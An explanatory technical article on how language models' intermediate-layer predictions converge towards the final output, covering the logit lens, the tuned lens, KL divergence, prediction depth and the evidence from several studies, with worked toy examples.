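# How language models' predictions converge across layers, and the evidence for it

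## What is an intermediate-layer prediction, and what counts as smooth convergence?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes those probabilities in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which adjusts the output of the layer before it. Normally only the last layer's output is turned into a prediction, but researchers can also decode the output of any earlier layer into a provisional prediction of the same form. Since 2020, researchers have reported that these provisional predictions move smoothly towards the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) called the sequence of decoded predictions the "prediction trajectory" and reported that it strongly tends to converge smoothly to the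 final output, with a lower error on real text at each successive layer.

If that is right, a model might be able to stop early on easy text and save computation. How much we can conclude from the finding depends on how we decode a layer and what we measure.

### From text to a next-token distribution

A model splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The full set of tokens is the vocabulary. GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). Six more open models have vocabularies of between about 128,000 and 201,000 tokens (Hu, 2026, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*).

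The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. From there on it keeps one such vector at every token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer has two parts, or sublayers:

- The attention sublayer computes a weighted sum of information from the vectors at the same position and at earlier ones. It is the only part that moves information between positions, and it never draws on later positions.
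- The feed-forward sublayer, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that most modern models normalize the vector before each sublayer. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models leave out the subtraction.

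If h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and F stands for everything the two sublayers add, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)).

F also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

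Some recent models have replaced the plain sum. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps several parallel vectors at each position and updates them by X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)), where A, B and C are small matrices that the model computes from its input and uses to mix the parallel vectors. In Kimi K3, layers draw on the outputs of earlier sublayers with varying weights, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes as attention over depth. In such models, "the vector after layer 12" could refer to more than one vector, so anyone who decodes it has to say which one they mean.

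### Decoding a layer before the last

In the standard design, every layer adds to a vector of the same length, so a researcher can apply the final normalization and the unembedding to h(l) at any depth. Belrose and colleagues write the model's real output as the same operation applied to the sum of h(l) and all later updates. Setting the later updates to zero gives the simplest readout, the logit lens. Its decoded distribution is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. Other readouts, such as the tuned lens, first pass the vector through a map trained for that layer.

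The model never computes these intermediate distributions in ordinary use, and ordinary training rewards only the final one. Lincroft and colleagues also caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information later layers rely on may never show up as a top-ranked token.

The choice of readout can greatly change how early a model's predictions appear to match its final choice. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared two readouts on two models of 32 billion parameters. With a trained readout, the top token after the first layer already matched the model's final choice at about 20% of positions, while an untrained readout gave almost no matches until the last stretch of layers. Every number that follows therefore depends on both the model and the readout.

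### The measures, on a vocabulary of three words

Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of" and the vocabulary has only three words. The model has three intermediate layers that we can decode, followed by a final output.

| State after | tea | coffee | water | Top word | KL to final (bits) | Rank of "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | tie | 0.43 | tied |
| Layer 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | coffee | 0.30 | 2 |
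| Layer 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | tea | 0.04 | 1 |
| Final output | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | tea | 0 | 1 |

**KL divergence.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole of a layer's distribution q with the final distribution p:

KL(final || layer) = Σ p(w) · log2( p(w) / q(w) ),

where the sum runs over all words w. It gives the average number of extra bits of surprise for someone who expects q when words actually occur with the probabilities p. For layer 2 the terms are 0.7 · log2(0.7/0.4) = 0.565 for tea, 0.2 · log2(0.2/0.5) = −0.264 for coffee and 0 for water, which makes 0.30 bits. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal.

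The KL divergence can fall steadily even when the top prediction changes along the way. In the table it falls at every step, from 0.43 to 0.30 to 0.04, although "coffee" becomes the top prediction at layer 2 and then loses that position.

KL is also not a distance, although researchers use "distance to the final output" as shorthand. Swapping p and q for layer 2 gives 0.34 bits instead of 0.30. The divergences through an intermediate layer can add up to less than the direct divergence. The divergence is 0.04 bits from the final output to layer 3 and 0.13 from layer 3 to layer 2, a total of 0.17, but it is 0.30 from the final output directly to layer 2. In *interpreting GPT*, Nostalgebraist pictured the distribution as jumping away from the input and then travelling smoothly to the output, but conceded in an addendum that this picture is misleading because KL does not measure lengths along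 a path in any space.

*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) notes that the KL at the last layer is zero by definition, because that layer's decoded distribution is the model's output. Any curve that starts above zero must therefore fall at some point, so only its shape before the last layer counts as evidence. The same paper considers an alternative target that puts all the probability on the model's top word. Against that target, even the final output in the example would score 0.51 bits, and an output that spreads its probability widely would score more.

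KL divergence has no upper limit. If a layer gives almost no probability to a word that is likely in the final output, that one position can contribute dozens of bits and raise the mean. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied the logit lens to 50 models and found a median divergence of 3.0 bits per byte of text between adjacent layers, with a standard deviation of 13. The median between a base model and its fine-tuned version was much lower, at 0.40 bits per byte, though part of that gap probably comes from the logit lens itself.

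**Perplexity** measures how well a layer predicts the actual text, without using the model's final output. It is 2 raised to the average of −log2 of the probability that the layer gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to a choice among three equally likely options. If the next word is "tea", the perplexity at this position is 3, 2.5, 1.67 and 1.43 across the layers. If it is "coffee", the perplexity is 3, 2, 3.33 and 5, so the layers predict the text less well from layer 2 onward even though KL to the final output keeps falling.

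**Top-1 agreement** is the share of positions at which a layer's most probable token matches the model's final choice. It misses probability shifts that leave the top token unchanged, and it can change when two nearly tied tokens switch rank, so it is useful to report it alongside KL. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports both for models of protein sequences. Low KL and high agreement at an early layer would suggest that later layers mostly sharpen an existing prediction, whereas persistently high KL and low agreement would mean that they still change it. Across the protein models, KL generally fell with depth and agreement rose.

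**Rank of the final token.** Top-1 agreement records the same miss whether the final token ranks second or 20,000th at an intermediate layer. The token's rank distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show how far apart the tokens' probabilities are. A token can also enter the top ten, drop out and come back, so *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) records both the first and last layers at which a token crosses a given rank.

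**Prediction depth** is the layer after which the top-ranked token no longer changes, which is layer 3 in the example. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced it for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They decoded each layer by looking up the 30 training images with the most similar internal state, and found that prediction depth was greater for images that were mislabelled or hard to make out. Belrose and colleagues applied the definition to language models. Other papers call prediction depth the settling layer or the saturation layer.

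A single late change can make the prediction depth high. If "tea" leads from layer 1 to layer 30, loses the lead at layer 31 and regains it at layer 32, the prediction depth is 32. The rest of the distribution also keeps changing after the top word is fixed. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied 60,000 tokens in GPT-2 XL and found that the second-ranked token tends to settle after the first, the third after the second, and so on down to the fifth. They found a weaker version of the same order in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights, so some of the regularity in these measures evidently comes from the architecture.

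*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) counts a token as settled once a layer's whole predicted distribution is close enough to the final one. It measures closeness with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds one bit. In the example, the values are 0.11, 0.08 and 0.01, so the layer at which the token settles depends on the threshold.

### A smooth average can hide sudden changes

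Most published curves show a mean over thousands of tokens, which can fall smoothly even if no single token converges gradually. For example, ten tokens in a ten-layer model might each start 5 bits from their final distributions. The first token drops to 0 at layer 1 and stays there, the second does the same at layer 2, and so on up to layer 10. The mean then falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 0, by 0.5 bits per layer.

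Ten tokens that each lose half a bit per layer produce the same line. You can distinguish the two cases by the spread across tokens. After layer 5, the standard deviation is 2.5 bits if the tokens jump and zero if they fall steadily. Baldock and colleagues raised a similar concern about summary numbers when they proposed prediction depth, writing that in practice "we are rarely concerned with only the average behavior of a model".

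Hu's measurements show how much the two views can differ. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, the two models for which Hu plots the curve, the mean KL to the final output decreases gradually with depth. Yet 85% of gpt-oss-20B's tokens reached their prediction depth only in the top quarter of the layers. Across all six models, this share ranged from 33% in the base model Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and it was above half in five of them. These figures come from the untrained readout on nine prompts, which may make predictions appear to settle later than they do. They also do not prove that the predictions changed abruptly, since two close candidates can swap places late in a gradual convergence.

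A model that takes in images as well as text shows more direct signs of sudden change. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the divergence between adjacent layers dropped rapidly to near zero after about the 18th layer, while the probabilities of individual tokens changed abruptly.

### Three claims under one name

"Smooth convergence" can mean any of the following, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

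1. The average divergence falls with depth. Over many tokens, the mean KL to the final output shrinks from layer to layer. A curve of means is enough to test this, provided the readout is stated.
2. Single predictions settle gradually. A typical token approaches its final distribution in many small steps and seldom turns back. Testing this takes trajectories for individual tokens, or at least their spread.
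3. Later layers can be dispensed with. The model would give the same output, or nearly the same, without them. Only experiments that leave layers out can test this, either by early exit, which produces the output from an intermediate layer and does not run the rest, or by layer skipping, which omits some layers and runs those after them.

The ten jumping tokens are consistent with the claim about averages but not with the one about single predictions. Even gradual settling would not make the later layers unnecessary. Prediction depth can be measured only after the final layer has run, and at layer 3 of the example, the table's first three rows don't guarantee that "tea" will keep its lead. Stopping there would also change the probabilities, so a program sampling words from the distribution would return "coffee" three times in ten instead of two. The upper layers at one position also supply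 information to the attention sublayers at later positions, so skipping them can change later tokens even when it doesn't change this one.

An early exit can also work when convergence is abrupt. If the prediction at every token position jumped straight to its final distribution at layer 5 of ten and stayed there, convergence would be as abrupt as possible, but exiting after layer 5 would still give the same next-token distribution as running all ten layers.

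## What did the first direct readouts show, and why did they fail on some models?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in August 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. As a formula, the decoded distribution at layer l is

q(l) = softmax( W · Norm(h(l)) ).

Norm is the final normalization and W is the unembedding. The readout needs no training, and a single run of the model gives the vectors for every layer.

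Decoding intermediate vectors this way was not guaranteed to produce anything readable. A network could rotate its vectors differently at every layer and undo the rotations just before the end. Its output would be the same, but its intermediate vectors would decode to gibberish. Nostalgebraist's explanation for why GPT-2 doesn't do this is based on the residual update h + F(h). A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so successive layers tend to keep the same coordinates unless there is a reason to switch.

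### Early guesses in GPT-2

Nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and later layers gave better guesses. At some positions, one of these phases was missing.

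The wrong guesses were often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers favoured "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they gave "oreceptor" before changing to "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", they gave "million", and the final output was a comma, although the next word in the abstract is "billion". The layers converge to the model's own output, which may be wrong.

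By the middle layers, the model's final top token usually ranked high already, even where the order of the leading candidates was still unsettled. The KL divergence to the final output also fell fairly smoothly with depth. Nostalgebraist wrote that the distributions often get close to the final one "long before the end". The evidence was colour plots for twenty consecutive tokens and a handful of other examples. The post showed a pattern worth measuring but gave no averages over a larger body of text.

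### The jump after the first layer

The decoded distribution changed abruptly at the first layer. Before that layer, the vector at each position is the embedding of the input token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and decode tokens, so the lens assigns nearly all of the probability to the input token. After one layer, the decoded distribution was already closer, by KL divergence, to the output 47 layers later than to the input. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift from input to output across the layers, but concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once.

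Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, pointed out that the plots showed only part of what was happening. A distribution that puts nearly all its probability on the input token leaves almost none for the tokens that the final output favours, so the KL divergence starts out very large and any change looks abrupt. They suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead, which amounts to measuring how improbable the input token has become at each layer.

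Nostalgebraist added those plots to the post. They still showed an abrupt change at the first layer, but the original plots had exaggerated it. The divergence now stayed below 30 on the colour scale, whereas the original plots had values well above 30. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. How well it was preserved depended on context, since the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across the layers. Rare words seemed to be preserved best, though "G" and "PT", the pieces of "GPT", did not fit that pattern.

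### A word that surfaces only at the end

The same post contains a clear exception to gradual convergence. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text saying that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but under the lens that word ranked low until the last few layers, even though "when people say" had appeared a few words earlier and the model could have just copied the word that followed it.

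A second test used text that repeats exactly, over and over. The repetition showed up in the upper half of the network but not in the lower half, even after several rounds.

Nostalgebraist suspected that the model keeps a representation of "plasma" at the position where the word first occurs and retrieves it late. Plots of the input token's rank gave this some support, because the first "plasma" stayed unusually well preserved. The lens can't confirm this, because the plot would look the same if a middle layer at the second position already held the word in a form that the unembedding does not decode. Either way, stopping the model halfway and decoding with the lens would have produced the wrong word.

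### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In May 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The lens barely worked on GPT-Neo. In a comment on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, Arora said the lens produced extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, though the results were somewhat better for the larger versions.

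Nostalgebraist's remedy was to keep the model's own last layer as part of the decoder:

q(l) = softmax( W · Norm( h(l) + F_last(h(l)) ) ).

Here F_last is what the last layer adds when it receives h(l) directly. This helped only partly. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The lens failed differently on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token. If the text ended in "cup of", for example, the lens would predict "of" as the next word. A readout with a trained correction recovers plausible predictions from the same vectors, so much of the apparent jump from repeating the input to giving an answer comes from the decoder.

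### What distorts the readout

Leaving out the later layers' additions is harmless if they average out to zero over many texts. But if the later layers always add roughly the same large vector, the model's output depends on that vector, and decoding without it distorts the result.

Direct decoding fails on GPT-Neo's token embeddings because they share a large constant vector. Arora compared pairs of embeddings in the 125-million-parameter version and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.225 for the small GPT-2. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Another commenter traced the high similarity to a constant offset. The embeddings had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11. Subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity to 0.0024. The offset contributes the same scores for every input and outweighs the rest of the embedding,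 so direct decoding returns the same token for every embedding.

Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of distortion and called it bias. For each layer, they averaged the decoded distributions over all positions in a dataset, did the same for the final outputs, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. A readout is unbiased if it gives every token the same average probability as the final output.

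A layer's predictions can differ from the final output at every position and still be unbiased on average. Suppose the final output gives tea, coffee and water probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at one position and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at another. The averages are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A layer that predicts these averages at both positions is 0.37 bits from the final output at each, but its bias is zero. A layer whose decoded distributions average 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a bias of 0.6 bits, because on average it gives "water" twice the probability that the final output does.

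For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the decoder. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

This bias affects any curve of mean KL against depth. The KL between two averaged distributions can never exceed the average of the individual KLs, so if the bias at a layer is 4 bits, the mean KL there is at least 4 bits, however much information about the next word the layer's vector contains. When the curve falls, part of the fall may come from the bias disappearing rather than from better predictions.

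Belrose and colleagues also found that in Pythia 12B, two entries of the vector have enormous variance from layer 4 onward and dominate every comparison between layers. Normalization then shrinks all the other entries. A decoder can go badly wrong if it relies on high-variance entries being present at a layer where they are absent, or the reverse.

With those two entries removed, the researchers could see a more gradual change across layers. They computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how the entries of the vector vary together across texts, and compared the matrices. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. The unembedding is fitted to the last layer's vectors, so applying it to an earlier layer may attach the wrong tokens to patterns that the model represents differently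 there.

These measurements offer a plausible explanation for the failures, but they don't show how much each cause contributes. The bias figures come from GPT-Neo-2.7B and the covariance figures from Pythia 12B. Belrose and colleagues say only that the lens "might" misinterpret early layers for these reasons.

### Why the trajectory is not a changing belief

Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased readout can't support interpreting the decoded distributions as beliefs updated on more evidence at each layer, because a rational forecaster can't know in advance which way she will change her mind. If she expects her forecast of rain tomorrow to average 40% over whatever news may arrive, she should put the chance at 40% today.

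The logit lens fails that test. If a layer gives "water" an average probability of 0.8 and the final output gives it an average of 0.4, we can predict before seeing the text that the probability of "water" will tend to fall after that layer. A gambler who knew this could make money in the long run by betting, at the layer's odds, on the tokens it systematically underrates.

Removing the bias would not by itself prove that the layers revise a prediction. A layer that always gave the average frequency of each word would show no bias, even though it ignored the text. The objection also applies more to the readout than to the model, because another decoder applied to the same vectors might have almost no bias.

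### How researchers use it now

The logit lens is still widely used, partly because it takes very little compute. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) introduced software that extends it to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 and can decode the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the decoded sequence as an "evolution of belief", with a warning that it may be noisy in early layers.

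The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, more cautiously describes the lens as correlational, meaning that a decoded token represents at most information that someone could recover from the vector, which the model may not use. Like some other papers, the survey omits the normalization step from the formula. Normalization rescales the vector, which changes how confident the decoded distribution looks, and its learned scale for each entry can also change which token comes first. Two studies that report "logit lens" results may therefore have computed different things.

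Other papers use the lens with caution. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied it to models that classify news as real or fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than A or B, so the paper relies on the upper layers and also reports probabilities restricted to the two letters. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) keeps the standard lens and discusses that choice as a limitation. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when an open model can stand in for a closed one, repeated its analysis with a trained readout on 100 prompts. The choice of readout did not appear to matter much there, though the check used one random seed and only some of the layers.

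*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in models, uses the lens to look for content that the final output doesn't show. One of its tools decodes layer 50 on 50 prompts and keeps only the positions where the KL divergence to the final output exceeds 12. However, a faulty readout could also produce divergences that large.

Some evidence suggests that the directions used by the lens have real effects inside a model. *MicroLens* (2026) pushed the vector at the last position towards the unembedding direction of a chosen word, such as the capital of a different country. From layer 7 onward, this made the chosen capital the top prediction for at least 90% of 79 items. This result is in tension with the view of Barez and colleagues that the lens is of little use for intervention. But it doesn't show that the lens reads early layers accurately, because anything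 a researcher adds to the residual stream can reach the unembedding and affect the output, whether or not the word was already among the model's candidates.

Methods built on the lens have also worked on some models but not others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a technique that compares the final probabilities with those decoded at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. DoLa is based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers. On one accuracy measure from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, DoLa improved two of ten models, left five unchanged and made three worse. Llama 1 7B, from the model family used in the original DoLa paper, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

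Da Silva and colleagues found that the decoded probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low through the early layers and then began to spike at the same layer. They took this as evidence against facts emerging gradually. But they used the untrained readout, which would also show a sudden late rise if the earlier layers held the answers in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

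## Is convergence smooth when each layer has its own trained readout?

The late spike that Da Silva and colleagues found could come from the models or from the untrained readout. Training a separate correction for every layer is one way to tell these apart. Belrose and colleagues did this with the tuned lens and concluded from the results that prediction trajectories converge smoothly.

### How the tuned lens works

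For each layer l, the tuned lens has a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l). Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator, because it converts that layer's vector into the form that the last layer normally produces. The decoded distribution is

q(l) = softmax( W · Norm( A(l) · h(l) + b(l) ) ).

Norm and W belong to the model and stay fixed while A(l) and b(l) are trained. If A(l) is the identity matrix and b(l) is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

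The vector b(l) corrects for what the later layers add to every text alike, and A(l) corrects for a change of coordinates. Suppose a layer's vector has two entries, and the first measures how strongly the text suggests "tea". The later layers swap the entries and always add 3 to the second, which the unembedding uses as the score for "tea". For the vector (2, 0), the logit lens gives "tea" a score of 0. A translator whose A(l) swaps the entries and whose b(l) adds 3 to the second turns the vector into (0, 5), which gives "tea" the correct score of 5.

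Training goes as follows:

1. Every translator starts at the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens.
2. The model, whose weights stay fixed, processes ordinary text. This yields the vectors at every layer and the final distribution at every position.
3. Gradient descent adjusts A(l) and b(l) to lower the average of KL(final || q(l)).
4. The process runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65.5 million tokens in total, while the step size shrinks linearly.

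Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Belrose and colleagues evaluated each model on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens from held-out text.

Each readout is trained to match the model's own distribution, not the word that came next. A readout trained on the actual words could learn facts about text that the model hasn't learned, which would overstate how much information the layer contains. Keeping the model's unembedding also keeps the readout small. For the largest GPT-2, A(l) has 2.56 million entries, whereas each layer's new unembedding would have about 80 million. When Belrose and colleagues trained new unembeddings, these needed more steps and larger batches, and often ended with a worse perplexity.

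### What the curves show

The main results come from the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which shares their architecture and training data. Perplexity on real text falls with each layer. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens gives lower perplexity at every depth, and the curves of separately trained models lie closer together.

The trained correction also improves predictions beyond what keeping the model's last layer in the decoder achieves. On BLOOM 560M, one of the models on which the logit lens fails, the tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens both with and without that last layer.

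The tuned lens also had far less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. This was likely given how the tuned lens is trained. In logistic regression, the fitted constant term makes the average predicted probability equal the observed frequency. The vector b(l) plays a similar role, but it has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can match the average token frequencies only approximately.

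Belrose and colleagues also tested translators on layers they were not trained on. They defined the transfer penalty as the increase in loss when one layer's translator is used to decode another layer. Penalties were low overall, especially between neighbouring layers. In Pythia 12B, penalties were lower between layers with more similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). Penalties were higher when a translator trained on a layer with the model's two high-variance entries was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

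Translators trained on one model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA, combined them with Vicuna's unembedding, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, the LLaMA translators raised the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference.

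### Linear shortcuts between layers

At about the same time, *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method with a different training target. For any two layers, it uses linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the later layer's vector from the earlier layer's. The fit minimizes the squared error between vectors, so it doesn't use the output distribution. It also takes much less computation than training the tuned lens.

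The matrices were fitted on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested on 3,000 more sentences. In the 48-layer GPT-2, mapping an early layer directly to the final layer gave the model's final top token at 28% to 45% of positions. Up to layer 44, this top-1 agreement was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the untrained readout.

The gap was larger in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The untrained readout almost never matched the final choice in the first ten layers, while the linear map matched it more than 25% of the time from layer 3 onward. Yom Din and colleagues checked by hand whether the top five words at each layer fitted the sentence grammatically. For BERT, 85.4% of the words fitted with the linear map, compared with 52.8% with the untrained readout.

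Matrices fitted on Wikipedia also worked on news sentences, and vice versa, though GPT-2's top-1 agreement fell by between 5.5% and 8% of its original value. A follow-up, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), replaced the full matrix with two thin ones that compress the vector to 1% of its width and then expand it again. For the largest GPT-2, that would mean compressing 1,600 numbers to 16.

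These results make it less likely that early agreement is an artifact of the tuned lens's loss function. They aren't conclusive, because the regression is also fitted to match the last layer.

### Does the training produce the convergence?

A lens trained to match the final output will match it to some degree whatever the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) therefore describes the tuned lens as the best predictor of the output at every depth "by construction". How much this weakens the smooth curves as evidence depends on what the training guarantees.

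Training does guarantee both ends of the curve, at least roughly. At any layer, a translator with A(l) set to zero outputs one fixed distribution for every text, and the best such distribution is the average of the final outputs. In the earlier example with two positions, that average was 0.37 bits from the final output at each. A well-trained lens would therefore score about 0.37 bits or better even on a layer whose vector contained nothing about the text. At the last layer, the identity gives the exact output and the divergence is zero. So the divergence must fall between the two ends, unless the first layer already contains everything needed for the final output. A successful fit must also beat the logit lens in KL on the training text, since training starts from the logit lens.

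Training the translators does not guarantee that predictions converge smoothly from the first layer to the last. Each translator has its own loss, which does not compare one layer with the next. The model's answer could become harder to decode for a few layers, and the lens would show it.

For example, suppose a model answers "tea" for half its inputs and "coffee" for the rest, always with near certainty. After layer 3, one entry of the vector, x, is +1 for tea and −1 for coffee. A second entry, s, is +1 or −1 at random. Layer 4 replaces x with x·s, and layer 5 multiplies by s again, which restores x. After layer 4, the two entries still determine the answer, but only through their product, which an affine map can't compute. Ignoring normalization, the best affine map gives each word a probability of one half. The divergence is therefore about 0 bits after layer 3, 1 bit after layer 4 and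 0 bits after layer 5.

A fall at every successive layer is therefore an empirical result. It means that in the models tested, layers did not on average scramble information that an affine map could already decode. Part of the reason is probably the residual stream. If a layer adds only a small update, the vectors before and after it are similar, and the best affine readouts of the two will perform similarly. That is a property of the model and not of the lens. (Belrose and colleagues also report that updates tend to point in the direction that lowers the loss, which would explain why the changes are improvements.)

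The low transfer penalties support this reading. If each translator had learned a mapping to the answer that worked only for its own layer, it should fail on the adjacent layer.

The early part of the curve is weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues compared several lenses on Anthropic's production models and found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity in roughly the first third of the layers. When they removed b(l), the lens's distributions became almost the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage at those depths came from b(l), which does not depend on the text. They conclude that the lens ignores its input there, which slightly overstates the result because h(l) still enters the formula. If their translators started at the identity, as in the original recipe, the matrix could also have stayed close to it because training barely changed it, rather than because there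 was nothing to correct. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tests the related concern that training itself biases the early predictions.

A constant can't explain everything that trained readouts find in early layers. It would give the same top token at every position, and no single token is likely to be GPT-2's final choice at 28% of positions. But much of that early agreement may come from the current word alone, since, for example, "of" often follows "cup". In that case, the early layers would hold a reasonable guess based on that word and little information from the rest of the text.

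A trajectory can contain information that the final answer does not. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, trained tuned lenses on three models that take images as well as text, and asked the models whether a given object was in a picture. They then trained small classifiers to recover facts about the picture from the decoded scores for "yes" and "no" across the layers. The classifiers recovered properties that the question had not mentioned, such as those of objects in the background. In general, they recovered more about the background from these trajectories than from an equal number of scores from the final output. The trajectories for two pictures can therefore differ measurably even when the answer is the same. Belrose and colleagues had already used such differences to detect malicious instructions in prompts.

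### Does the model use what the lens decodes?

A trained readout can rely on patterns that the model itself doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests to see whether the tuned lens does this.

The first test checked whether the directions that most affect the lens's output also affect the model's output. To erase a direction, the researchers replaced the vector's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. They measured the direction's influence as the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after the erasure. They searched for the most influential direction, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Finally, they erased the same directions inside the model, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the model's output changed.

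At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model was 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order for both. No direction had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

This rules out a lens that relies mainly on features the model never uses. But a direction can matter to both the lens and the model for different reasons: later layers might use it as one input to a long computation, while the lens relies only on its correlation with the usual result.

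The second test is stricter because it measures whether the lens and the model respond in the same way. At one position, Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of the vector lying along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another, randomly chosen text. They then compared how the log-probabilities of all tokens changed in the lens and in the model, giving more weight to likely tokens. The similarity score is 1 if the two sets of changes are proportional and −1 if they are opposite. For instance, the score is 1 if the odds of "tea" against every other word double in the lens and quadruple in the model.

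In Pythia 160M, the average similarity was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Some of the rise with depth is expected, since fewer layers remain that could respond differently from the lens. Similarity is lowest in the early layers, where the tuned lens also differs most from the logit lens.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) repeated both kinds of test on the 48-layer GPT-2 and compared the tuned lens with the OCA (optimal constant attention) lens. The OCA lens keeps the feed-forward sublayers of the remaining layers and replaces only the output of each attention sublayer with a trained constant, whereas the tuned lens replaces all the remaining layers with an affine map. With the OCA lens, the model can still process the information already at a position but can't add any from earlier words.

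The OCA lens scored better on both causal measures at every layer. It also came much closer to the model's output, although it has far fewer trained parameters. Its average loss dropped below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. Evidently, the position held nearly all the context it needed by that depth, and an affine map can't imitate most of the processing that remained. Yom Din and colleagues found something similar in a 24-layer GPT-2, where replacing attention sublayers with linear maps did less damage than replacing feed-forward ones.

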